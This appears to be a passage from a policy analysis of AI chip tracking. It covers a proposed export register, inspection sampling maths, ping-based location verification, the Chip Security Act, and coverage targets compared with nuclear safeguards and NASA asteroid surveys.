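Under the CNAS draft, an owner must report when more than 100 controlled items change owner or location within three months, if a foreign company or place is involved. The previous owner files the report by the end of the following month. For each item it gives

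- the serial number, or whichever identifier on the device is hardest to tamper with
- the product name and export category
- whether the owner has declared the item lost
- the name and contact details of the new owner, and of whoever owns or operates the new site
- the dates on which the transfer should begin and end.

The Bureau would keep the reports in its own database.

| Event | Effect on the owner's stock | Does the CNAS draft require a report? |
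|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Adds chips | Yes |
| Sale or gift | Removes chips | Yes |
| Move between two of the owner's buildings | None, but the site changes | Yes |
| Merger or takeover | May move the whole stock to a new owner | Yes, if a new entity gains control |
| Loan or lease | None | No |
| Failure or scrapping on site | Removes chips | No |

Because leases are exempt, the register would not show that a Chinese company was renting chips in Malaysia. Chips that broke and stayed in the building would remain on the register indefinitely.

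The draft would also leave out many working chips. It applies only to transfers after a start date, so a chip already installed abroad would stay off the register until someone sold or moved it. A one-off declaration of existing stock would fix this. The register would also exclude chips that remain American-owned and in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so a register of chips abroad could cover at most about 28% of the total.

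Smugglers could exploit the 100-item threshold. Twenty shell companies that each moved 100 H100s a quarter would move 8,000 in a year without having to report any. That is enough chips for a year-long training run of 10^26 FLOP. The effective threshold could be even higher, because the export category in the draft covers computers that contain advanced chips. If an eight-chip server counts as one item, the threshold is 800 chips. A final rule should count individual chips and add together the purchases of companies under common control.

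### Reconciling the register with a count

To check one owner's entries, an inspector calculates how many chips should be there and counts how many are:

*expected stock = opening stock + additions − removals*

*unaccounted-for chips = expected stock − chips counted*

A hypothetical cloud company's year might look like this.

| Line | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 1 January | 10,000 |
| Bought | +2,500 |
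| Sold | −1,200 |
| Scrapped, with evidence | −150 |
| Expected stock, 31 December | 11,150 |
| Counted | 11,040 |
| Unaccounted for | 110 |

The gap is about 1%, but the register can be wrong about more chips than the totals show. Suppose the inspector reads the serial numbers and finds that 170 recorded chips are absent, while 60 chips in the racks are not registered to this owner. The net difference is still 110. The 60 extra chips may belong to another company, whose own count will then be too low, or they may never have been registered.

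Under the CNAS deadline, the seller can report a transfer made on 1 December as late as 31 January, so an inspector who counts chips on 31 December should wait a month before comparing the results with the register. The rules also need to make one party responsible for chips in transit, because otherwise both buyer and seller might count them, or neither might.

Chips that an owner declares lost should still count as unaccounted for. If such declarations removed chips from the expected stock, a smuggler could hide diverted chips by declaring them lost.

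### How many chips to inspect

The Bureau can't count every chip abroad. According to CNAS, it had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Aird propose random checks instead. The Bureau would draw serial numbers from the register, then either send an inspector or ask the owner to mail in those chips at short notice.

If a fraction *f* of the recorded chips is missing, a single random check finds its chip in place with probability 1 − *f*. All *n* checks do so with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

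*P = 1 − (1 − f)^n*

| Share of recorded chips missing | Checks for 90% confidence | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the register, so even a large register takes little work to sample. If 299 sampled chips are all in place, the Bureau can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the registered chips are missing, whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million.

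To be 90% confident of detecting 10,000 missing chips, Grunewald and Aird suggest larger samples of 500 checks for a register of 1 million chips and 4,600 for a register of 10 million. But these samples would give about 99% confidence, and half as many checks would be enough for 90%.

But 1% of a large register can be a lot of computing power. In a register of 1 million H100s, it is 10,000 chips, more than the 8,000 needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. So it makes sense to choose the sample size based on the number of missing chips that would matter. Detecting 8,000 missing chips with 95% confidence takes 373 checks in a register of 1 million and 3,744 in a register of 10 million.

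The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from the whole register. Suppose 1,000 sites have 1,000 chips each, and smugglers have taken all the chips from ten sites. If inspectors drew 299 chips from the full list, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If they instead picked one site at random and checked 299 chips there, the chance would be only 1%. Random checks could therefore require visits to hundreds of buildings, which makes the mail-in option attractive.

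A check can also fail to spot a missing chip, for instance because the owner has moved its serial number to another device. If each check had a 50% chance of spotting a missing chip, it would take 598 checks instead of 299.

A single missing chip shows that the register is wrong, but not what share of chips is missing. If 3 of 299 chips checked were missing, the best estimate of that share would be 1%, with a 95% range from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

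Even a perfect result applies only to the chips on the register. If the register contains 1 million chips and another 200,000 were never entered, inspectors could find every chip they looked for while the register covered only 83% of the stock. Checking more chips from the register would not reveal the gap. The Bureau could look for unregistered chips by checking serial numbers in data centres against the register, but only in buildings that inspectors can enter.

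A better safeguard is to register every chip when it leaves the factory. Grunewald and Aird accept that exporters and resellers may fail to report sales, and they rely on inspections to discourage this. Inspectors may later ask to see a registered chip, so an owner who sells one secretly takes a risk, but there is no such risk with a chip that was never registered. Under factory registration, the designer would have to account for each chip until a buyer took over the responsibility, and the Bureau could compare the total with production records.

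### Checking location by signal delay

An authority can remotely check which country a chip is in. The usual method relies on "landmark" servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a short message, or ping. The chip replies with a digital signature that only its secret key can produce, and the landmark times the round trip.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal travels faster. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's signed reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a request, the round trip was at most 1,500 km, so the chip is no more than 750 km away and can't be in China. Grunewald, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes the test as a way to rule out that a chip is further away than it should be.

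The method can't prove that a chip has left. A congested network or a deliberate pause makes a chip seem farther away than it is, so a chip that replies slowly may still be in Malaysia. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in China or just switched off.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the method's median error at about 60 miles when a dozen or more landmarks reply. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites, second-hand, an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles in the best case. Either level of accuracy is usually enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait. The method also can't show whether a chip is in the building listed in the register, or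 who is using it. Pings could therefore check the country for every connected chip, but an inspector would still have to confirm the site.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared several methods and found signal delay the most promising. It also looks fairly cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would need only a firmware update, because its chips already have the necessary hardware, and that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. CNAS suggests that buyers verify new chips within a month of shipping and regularly afterward. The chip designer would keep a running list and investigate any sizeable batch that went missing.

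Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key. A computer in Malaysia could then use the key to respond in place of a chip in China. They propose identifying each chip by physical features of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small tests.

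Support also depends on the chip's generation. Voltgrid News cites a report that Nvidia supports the signed proof of identity only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, although Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Unless Nvidia extends support to H100s and H200s, the roughly 4 million it had sold outside China by late 2025 would need physical checks.

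Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a free way for customers to monitor their chips. The tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The requirement is meant to let the Bureau audit the identity and location of their chips. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

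Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about 1.4% of the 7 million or so Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold outside China by late 2025. Its share of all such chips sold to date is probably lower. The new requirement should raise the share, but Nvidia has not said when it starts, which chips it includes or what happens to a company that refuses. A smuggler's front company has little reason to install the tool unless Nvidia and the server makers stop supplying anyone who doesn't.

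### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which would make location checks a legal requirement, was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and congressional leaders have since agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his approval was the last one needed. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and negotiators had not released the final text.

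*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Secretary one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The 2025 version allowed six months. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

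A mechanism could be software that answers pings or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Accounts differ on who would choose. Rehman reads the bill as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department, while the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes it as the companies' decision, though the department could demand a second mechanism. The choice would greatly affect what anyone could measure, because pings could give a figure for every connected chip each month, while a yearly audit would leave eleven months in which chips could disappear.

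Rehman points out that the word "periodic" allows inspections on a fixed schedule, so an owner who knows the date can borrow chips to fill the racks. The sampling formula assumes that owners don't do this.

The House text requires a way to detect diversion, but it would not by itself create a central registry of chips. The nearest US equivalent now in force seems to be the licensing and reporting under the Bureau's November 2026 rule. Starting in 1996, the Bureau also required reports on exports of some high-performance computers, but Grunewald and Aird note that this rule is no longer in use.

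Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, plans a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Owners of unlisted chips would then have a reason to register them, because an unregistered chip would not work.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors use the same stock equation. They take a plant's opening stock of uranium or plutonium, add receipts, subtract shipments and compare the result with what they measure. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero because powders and liquids stick in pipes and every measurement has some error. A plant that processes 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could show a gap of 10 kg with nothing stolen, which is more than the 8 kg that the International Atomic Energy Agency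 treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors accept gaps that measurement error can explain and investigate larger ones. They also use seals and cameras, because measurement alone could miss a theft.

This tolerance doesn't carry over to chips. They come in whole numbers, so an inspector who reads every serial number correctly has no measurement error to allow for. With a 1% tolerance on a register of 1 million chips, 10,000 could go missing without explanation. Late paperwork and misread labels will still produce gaps, but owners can resolve those, so it makes more sense to set a deadline for explaining each missing chip than to accept a percentage of missing chips.

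Grunewald and Aird list other differences. Radioactive material can injure the people who carry it, and sensors can detect it. Neither is true of chips, so they are easier to smuggle. But a few companies design nearly all advanced chips, while nuclear material has more suppliers and a more dispersed supply chain, so chips are easier to register at the source. Both goods matter enough to national security that a government might help the smugglers.

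### Objections and replies

Chip makers have questioned whether location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that the technology works, although customers install it voluntarily, so it hasn't been tested against many determined smugglers.

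Nvidia's main security objection is that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, replies that the Act forbids such features. But the passage it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch, which doesn't stop a company from adding one. Still, a ping needs only a signed reply, and the chip's owner decides whether to take part. For data centres that keep their chips offline for security, the Center for AI Safety suggests on-site audits instead.

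Cost is a weaker objection. Grunewald and Aird estimate that a registry with random inspections would cost the Bureau $10–12 million a year. Each exporting company would also need about one full-time employee, since large sellers already track their products in software. The higher figure is the price of about 480 H100s at $25,000 each, but it is also about a fifth of the Bureau's $55 million enforcement budget. The estimate dates from 2023, when Grunewald and Aird thought that only hundreds of chips were reaching China each year. The cheaper CNAS version relies on emailed spreadsheets and has no inspection programme.

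Buyers and resellers worry more about delay. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a hub in Malaysia. He said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance under the November rule, and that the rules risked "vilifying an entire region". He would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence, though, if it helped his customers get approval. The Bureau could openly offer faster licences to buyers whose chips keep answering pings.

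Companies may also object to a government database that shows how much computing power each of them has and where. Grunewald and Aird reply that the register would barely affect individuals, because large businesses own nearly all of these chips, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses annual reports to track some devices containing radioactive material. Their reply addresses concerns about privacy better than concerns about trade secrets. If the register leaked, thieves and saboteurs would also learn where the chips are. As with reports of training runs, the Bureau could keep the entries confidential and publish totals.

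Sovereignty is the hardest problem. A US registry would impose duties on a Malaysian company that sells chips to an Indonesian one, and American inspectors can't enter a foreign building without permission. According to CNAS, local law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit the Bureau's investigations in China. Grunewald and Aird expected that stricter enforcement would not noticeably harm relations with China, though one of their reviewers disagreed. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three chip measures planned for the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its complaint covered sales restrictions as well as tracking, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

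Other governments have more to gain. Grunewald and Aird argue that better enforcement would reduce the need for wider licensing, which would keep the market open to buyers in countries like Malaysia. Such a country could also run the inspections itself and share the results with Washington, so that fewer American officials would work there. The Bureau would then have to trust the local inspectors, or repeat some of their checks.

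## Setting a coverage target and reporting it without misleading

In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids and comets larger than about 1 km, and in 2005 Congress added a goal of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres across. Like a coverage target for training runs or chips, each goal is a share of a population that nobody has fully counted.

### What the asteroid surveys achieved

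NASA's effort to find 90% of near-Earth objects over 1 km went well, although the first estimate of their number was badly wrong. JPL (1998), the NASA laboratory that hosted the new search office, put the total at 2,000. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gives the deadline as 2008 and reports that NASA was close to the goal by 2009. Mainzer, Grav and colleagues (2011), in *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects*, concluded that NASA had met it. They also estimated that there were only 981 asteroids of that size, about half the original figure, so NASA could not have met a fixed target of 1,800 objects (90% of 2,000).

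NASA missed the second deadline, 2020. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), astronomers had found 24% of the objects over 140 metres by September 2014 and about 45% by April 2025. In response, Congress told NASA to prioritise a new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, and to report every year until it reaches 90%. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) puts the launch no earlier than September 2027. The telescope would need 10 to 12 years to reach the goal, so NASA will probably be almost two decades late.

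Astronomers estimate the total number of near-Earth asteroids by capture-recapture. They check how many of the asteroids in a new survey are already in the catalogue, and use simulations to correct for those that are hard to see from Earth. *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated* (2021) applied the method separately to four surveys and found no significant differences between them. Mainzer's team used an infrared telescope that detected known and unknown asteroids in the same way. Of the 428 it detected, 314 were already known.

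Even so, the estimates differ. *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) puts the share found at 36% for objects over 140 metres, compared with 44% in two earlier studies. For objects over 1 km, it gives 88% (range 86% to 91%), compared with 91% and 95.5% in the earlier studies. If the 88% estimate is right, astronomers were still slightly short of the 1998 goal in early 2023, long after Mainzer's team had concluded that NASA had met it.

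The estimates are uncertain partly because the goals refer to diameter, while most surveys measure brightness. A large, dark asteroid can look as bright as a small, reflective one. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) allowed for differences in reflectivity and estimated about 20,000 objects over 140 metres. The ATLAS study, which assumed a single reflectivity, estimated about 30,600. Counts of training runs have a similar problem when the threshold is in FLOP but the evidence is a benchmark score.

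Reported shares can also change years later. Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (September 2014) gave an official figure of 10% for the share of objects over 140 metres that had been found. The Inspector General now gives 24% for the same month. Comparing the old 10% with the 45% reported for 2025 would suggest that coverage had more than quadrupled, but on the newer figures it nearly doubled.

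### Why the target worked, and why compute is harder

Outsiders can check NASA's progress towards its asteroid goals because the catalogue is public and astronomers with different telescopes can estimate the total independently. The goals probably also helped to raise money. At a 1998 congressional hearing, according to an account on SpaceRef, NASA committed to raise the search budget to about $3.5 million a year. By 2025 the budget for the observation programme was $41 million. The goals were not the only reason for the increase, since the 1998 commitment also followed several television documentaries and a false alarm about an asteroid.

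A register of AI compute goes out of date much faster than a catalogue of near-Earth asteroids. The asteroids last for millions of years, so an old catalogue with good orbits stays useful. The world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. At that rate, a register that listed 90% of it and then stopped adding chips would cover only 27% a year later.

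The definition of a large training run can also change. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold, and developers can get more capability from the same number of FLOP.

The biggest difference from counting asteroids is that people can hide chips and training runs. Capture-recapture works for asteroids because they do nothing to avoid either survey, but a developer can keep a run off every list. Small sites are also hard to find even when nobody is hiding them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes satellites as reliable for finding sites above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and warns that they might fail below that.

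### Has anyone proposed a number?

No government or research group appears to have proposed a numerical coverage target for training runs or AI chips. The closest published goals are absolute. Koopmanschap and Barten, who reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements, define success as having all chips above the agreed threshold end up in monitored facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to power off any AI hardware whose use inspectors can't adequately verify.

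A rule that every advanced chip and large training run must be accounted for makes sense for a ban, because a single hidden site could be enough to break the ban. The rule is much less useful for tracking progress, because a country that went from 40% to 85% coverage would fail in both years. Nobody could ever prove that the last chip had been found, either. A percentage target could serve as a milestone on the way to such a rule, or stand alone where no ban exists.

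### Writing a target that someone can test

A target like "90% of large runs" leaves most of the important choices unspecified. A usable target specifies the population, the threshold, the required strength of evidence, the weighting and the date. It also specifies who will independently measure the result and how to treat uncertainty. The two targets below are illustrations, not proposals from any organisation.

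| Element | Illustrative target for runs | Illustrative target for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Original training runs behind all models released worldwide by 31 December 2027 | All data-centre AI chips operating worldwide on 31 December 2028 |
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP, including all later training of the same model | No minimum size of site |
| Evidence | Named developer, and training compute known to within a factor of three | Named owner and named site |
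| Weighting | By count, with the compute-weighted share beside it | By H100-equivalents, with the number of chips beside it |
| Date of measurement | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2029 |
| Measurer | A group that neither compiles the list nor takes money from developers | A group that neither compiles the list nor takes money from chip makers or owners |
| Pass mark | Best estimate at least 90%, low end of the 90% range at least 75% | Best estimate at least 70%, low end of the 90% range at least 55% |

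The low end of the range matters because the total is so uncertain. If a target counted as met whenever the high end passed it, a group could meet the target by making its estimate less certain. The database of AI data centres covers an estimated 46% of operating computing power, with a range of 30% to 79%, so it would already meet a 70% target under that rule.

Whoever measures coverage should also be someone other than the compiler of the database. Epoch AI is open about its methods and uncertainty, but it estimates the coverage of its own databases. The asteroid surveys had NASA's Inspector General and several groups of astronomers to question the official numbers.

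Current public evidence would not meet the coverage target for runs. Epoch AI has named three models above 10^26 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning forecast that developers would have released seven by the end of 2025, with a range of 3 to 11. Coverage at that date was therefore about 43%, with a range of 27% to 100%. The same three models would be only 13% of the 24 they forecast for the end of 2026, though mostly because there is no newer list.

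The forecast for the end of 2027 is 47 such models, with a range of 27 to 81. A list of 43 would pass the 90% mark if the total were 47, but if the total were 81, it would cover only 53% and miss the mark. Adding models to the list won't solve this without a better estimate of the total, which could come, for example, from comparing the EU's confidential notifications with a public list.

The baseline for the chip target is at most 46%, with a low end of 30%, so it misses both parts of the target. The main gap is in knowing where the chips are, since about 78% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 had a named owner. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2028, reaching 70% would require locating between nine and ten times as much computing power as now.

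Neither target requires verification, because there is almost no baseline for it. Nobody publishes the share of the world's chips that an outsider has physically counted. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers only a small share of the company's chips and monitors them remotely. It would make sense to publish the verified share from the start and set a target for it later.

### What a small gap permits

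Even 99% coverage can leave room for a lot of training. Epoch AI counts 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and 1% of that is 200,000. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 chip-years, so the missing 1% could do about 25 such runs a year.

| Share unaccounted for | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10^26 FLOP per year | Runs of 10^27 FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 25 | 2.5 |
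| 10% | 2 million | 250 | 25 |
| 22% (no named owner at the end of 2025) | 4.4 million | 550 | 55 |

These are upper limits because they assume that the missing chips are used only for large training runs and that each developer has enough of them in one place. But many probably belong to small cloud companies. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about a quarter of the stock without a named owner to China, and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

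However, scattered chips may not stay harmless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training could let developers combine small clusters for large runs. Small undiscovered asteroids can't combine into a large one in this way. The missing 1% would fit into 20 sites of 10 megawatts each, around the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

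A fixed percentage also lets more chips go unaccounted for as the stock grows. If the stock has reached 42 million H100-equivalents, as the trend in sales suggests, 1% of it is now enough for more than 50 training runs of 10^26 FLOP a year. A chip target should therefore limit unaccounted-for chips in H100-equivalents as well as by percentage.

### How a share can rise while knowledge does not

Raising the threshold is the easiest way to improve a coverage figure. Suppose ten runs exceed 10^25 FLOP and a list contains only the three largest, at 6 × 10^26, 2 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The list covers 30% of the runs. If the other seven are all below 5 × 10^25 FLOP, raising the threshold to that level increases the same list's coverage to 100%. There can be good reasons to raise a threshold, so the change alone isn't evidence of manipulation.

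A group can also limit the total it measures coverage against to companies that cooperate. On Epoch AI's older list of clusters, a group that included only companies as open as Meta would have reported 43% coverage, almost three times the average for the eight large companies.

Dropping difficult cases also raises reported coverage. Leaving out the Chinese companies that are not listed separately would raise the share of computing power with a named owner from 78% to 83% without identifying any new owners. The poor quality of Chinese data is a reason to keep these companies in the total, although an analyst could also cite it to defend leaving them out.

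Stale data are probably the most common problem, and using them is usually an honest mistake. The sites in Epoch AI's data-centre database held roughly 17 million H100-equivalents in late 2026. Dividing that by the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025 gives 106%, which is clearly wrong because coverage can't exceed 100%. If the sites had held 14 million, the same mistake would have produced a believable 88%.

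The last problem arises when money or praise depends on registration. A company can fill in a form much faster than an inspector can check it, so a programme under pressure will collect forms rather than check them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that reports by developers don't replace external oversight. Asteroid catalogues have a similar problem. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, Mainzer and colleagues, 2023) found that astronomers had observed almost half of the listed near-Earth asteroids for less than seven days, which leaves them "basically lost".

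| Problem | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | The share jumps in the year the definition changes | Report the old and new thresholds side by side for at least two years |
| Only cooperative firms | The total refers to "participating" or "reporting" companies | Define the population by runs or chips, and count companies that don't answer as missing |
| Dropped cases | The total shrinks, or grows more slowly than chip sales | Keep an "undetermined" line and include it in the total |
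| Stale data | The list and the total have different dates, or no dates | Measure both on the same day and replace the figure within six months |
| Registration without checks | Registrations rise while inspections don't | Publish the registered share beside the results of random checks, and tie funding to the checks |

Random checks can also correct the reported coverage figure. If a register lists 90% of all chips and inspectors find 95% of a random sample of the listed chips in place, the register correctly accounts for about 86% of all chips.

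### Does coverage have anything to do with safety?

Critics can fairly object that coverage measures how much an authority knows about training runs and chips, not safety. Registering a dangerous model doesn't make it less dangerous. A government could reach 90% coverage of large runs and announce the figure as a success without acting on the information. Work on coverage also uses money and staff that could go to testing models.

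Collecting more detail may also create security risks. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, considers a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. It argues that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, so solving one verification problem can make another worse. This is a good reason not to collect every available detail, but a weaker reason not to publish totals, which reveal little about any one company.

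The main reply to the critics is that other safety measures depend on coverage. If a government knows about 60% of large runs, a rule requiring safety tests can reach at most 60% of them, however good the tests are. If developers test only half of those, the tests reach 30% of all large runs. Accident statistics also depend on coverage, because ten serious incidents among 20 large models is ten times the rate of ten among 200.

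Asteroid surveys, like chip inventories, don't prevent harm by themselves. NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, but that method only works on asteroids that someone has found. Finding an asteroid is still more useful than finding a chip, because knowing where a chip is barely helps predict what someone will train on it next month. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit well, they can often predict for decades whether it will hit Earth. In early 2025, the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit in 2032 rose above 1%, and further observations soon made it negligible.

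The reply therefore justifies coverage only as a means to an end. A government that publishes a coverage figure should also publish the share of covered runs that received an outside safety evaluation. If coverage rises for several years but the evaluated share doesn't, the critics are right about that programme.

### What a funder could reasonably pay for

Private money is probably best spent on a better estimate of the total. The range for the share of chips at known sites, 30–79%, is so wide that coverage could more than double without anyone being able to tell. Narrowing it to 40–55% would make a target testable, though it would add nothing to any list. Extending Epoch AI's estimates of chip use beyond five developers would also help show where unlisted runs could take place.

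A second list of large training runs would also be valuable if its compilers didn't consult Epoch AI's database. Researchers could then use the overlap between the two lists to estimate a rough minimum for the total number of runs.

A funder could also pay a separate group to audit the coverage figures every year. The auditors would save copies of the lists, recheck a random sample of entries and recalculate past shares with the latest totals. This work needs steady funding more than a large budget. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that, as of May 2025, only one full-time civil servant oversaw the agency's planetary defence office, and considered the lack of staff a threat to its long-term plans.

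Physical checks are harder to fund privately, because only a government can force a company to admit inspectors. A foundation could pay for a pilot with cloud companies that volunteer. This would show what a check costs and how often serial numbers are wrong, but not how many chips are missing elsewhere, since smugglers wouldn't volunteer. A government would need to run a full registry with random inspections, which Grunewald and Aird priced at $10–12 million a year.

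Grants should not pay per entry. Astronomers discovered 3.6 times as many near-Earth asteroids in 2022 as in 2011, according to figures from Grav and colleagues, but only 1.5 times as many that were bright enough to count toward the 140-metre goal. Most of the growth came from small objects. A grant that paid for each new model or chip owner would also yield mostly small ones, because they are more numerous.

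A grantee's payment should not depend on the share going up, since the easiest way to raise it is to choose a smaller total. A safer agreement would pay for a published measurement, whatever the result. The first grant could cover a year of work on the baseline, and the target percentage could be set after that. NASA set its first goal when its estimate of the total was about twice the true number, and estimates of large AI training runs are even less certain.
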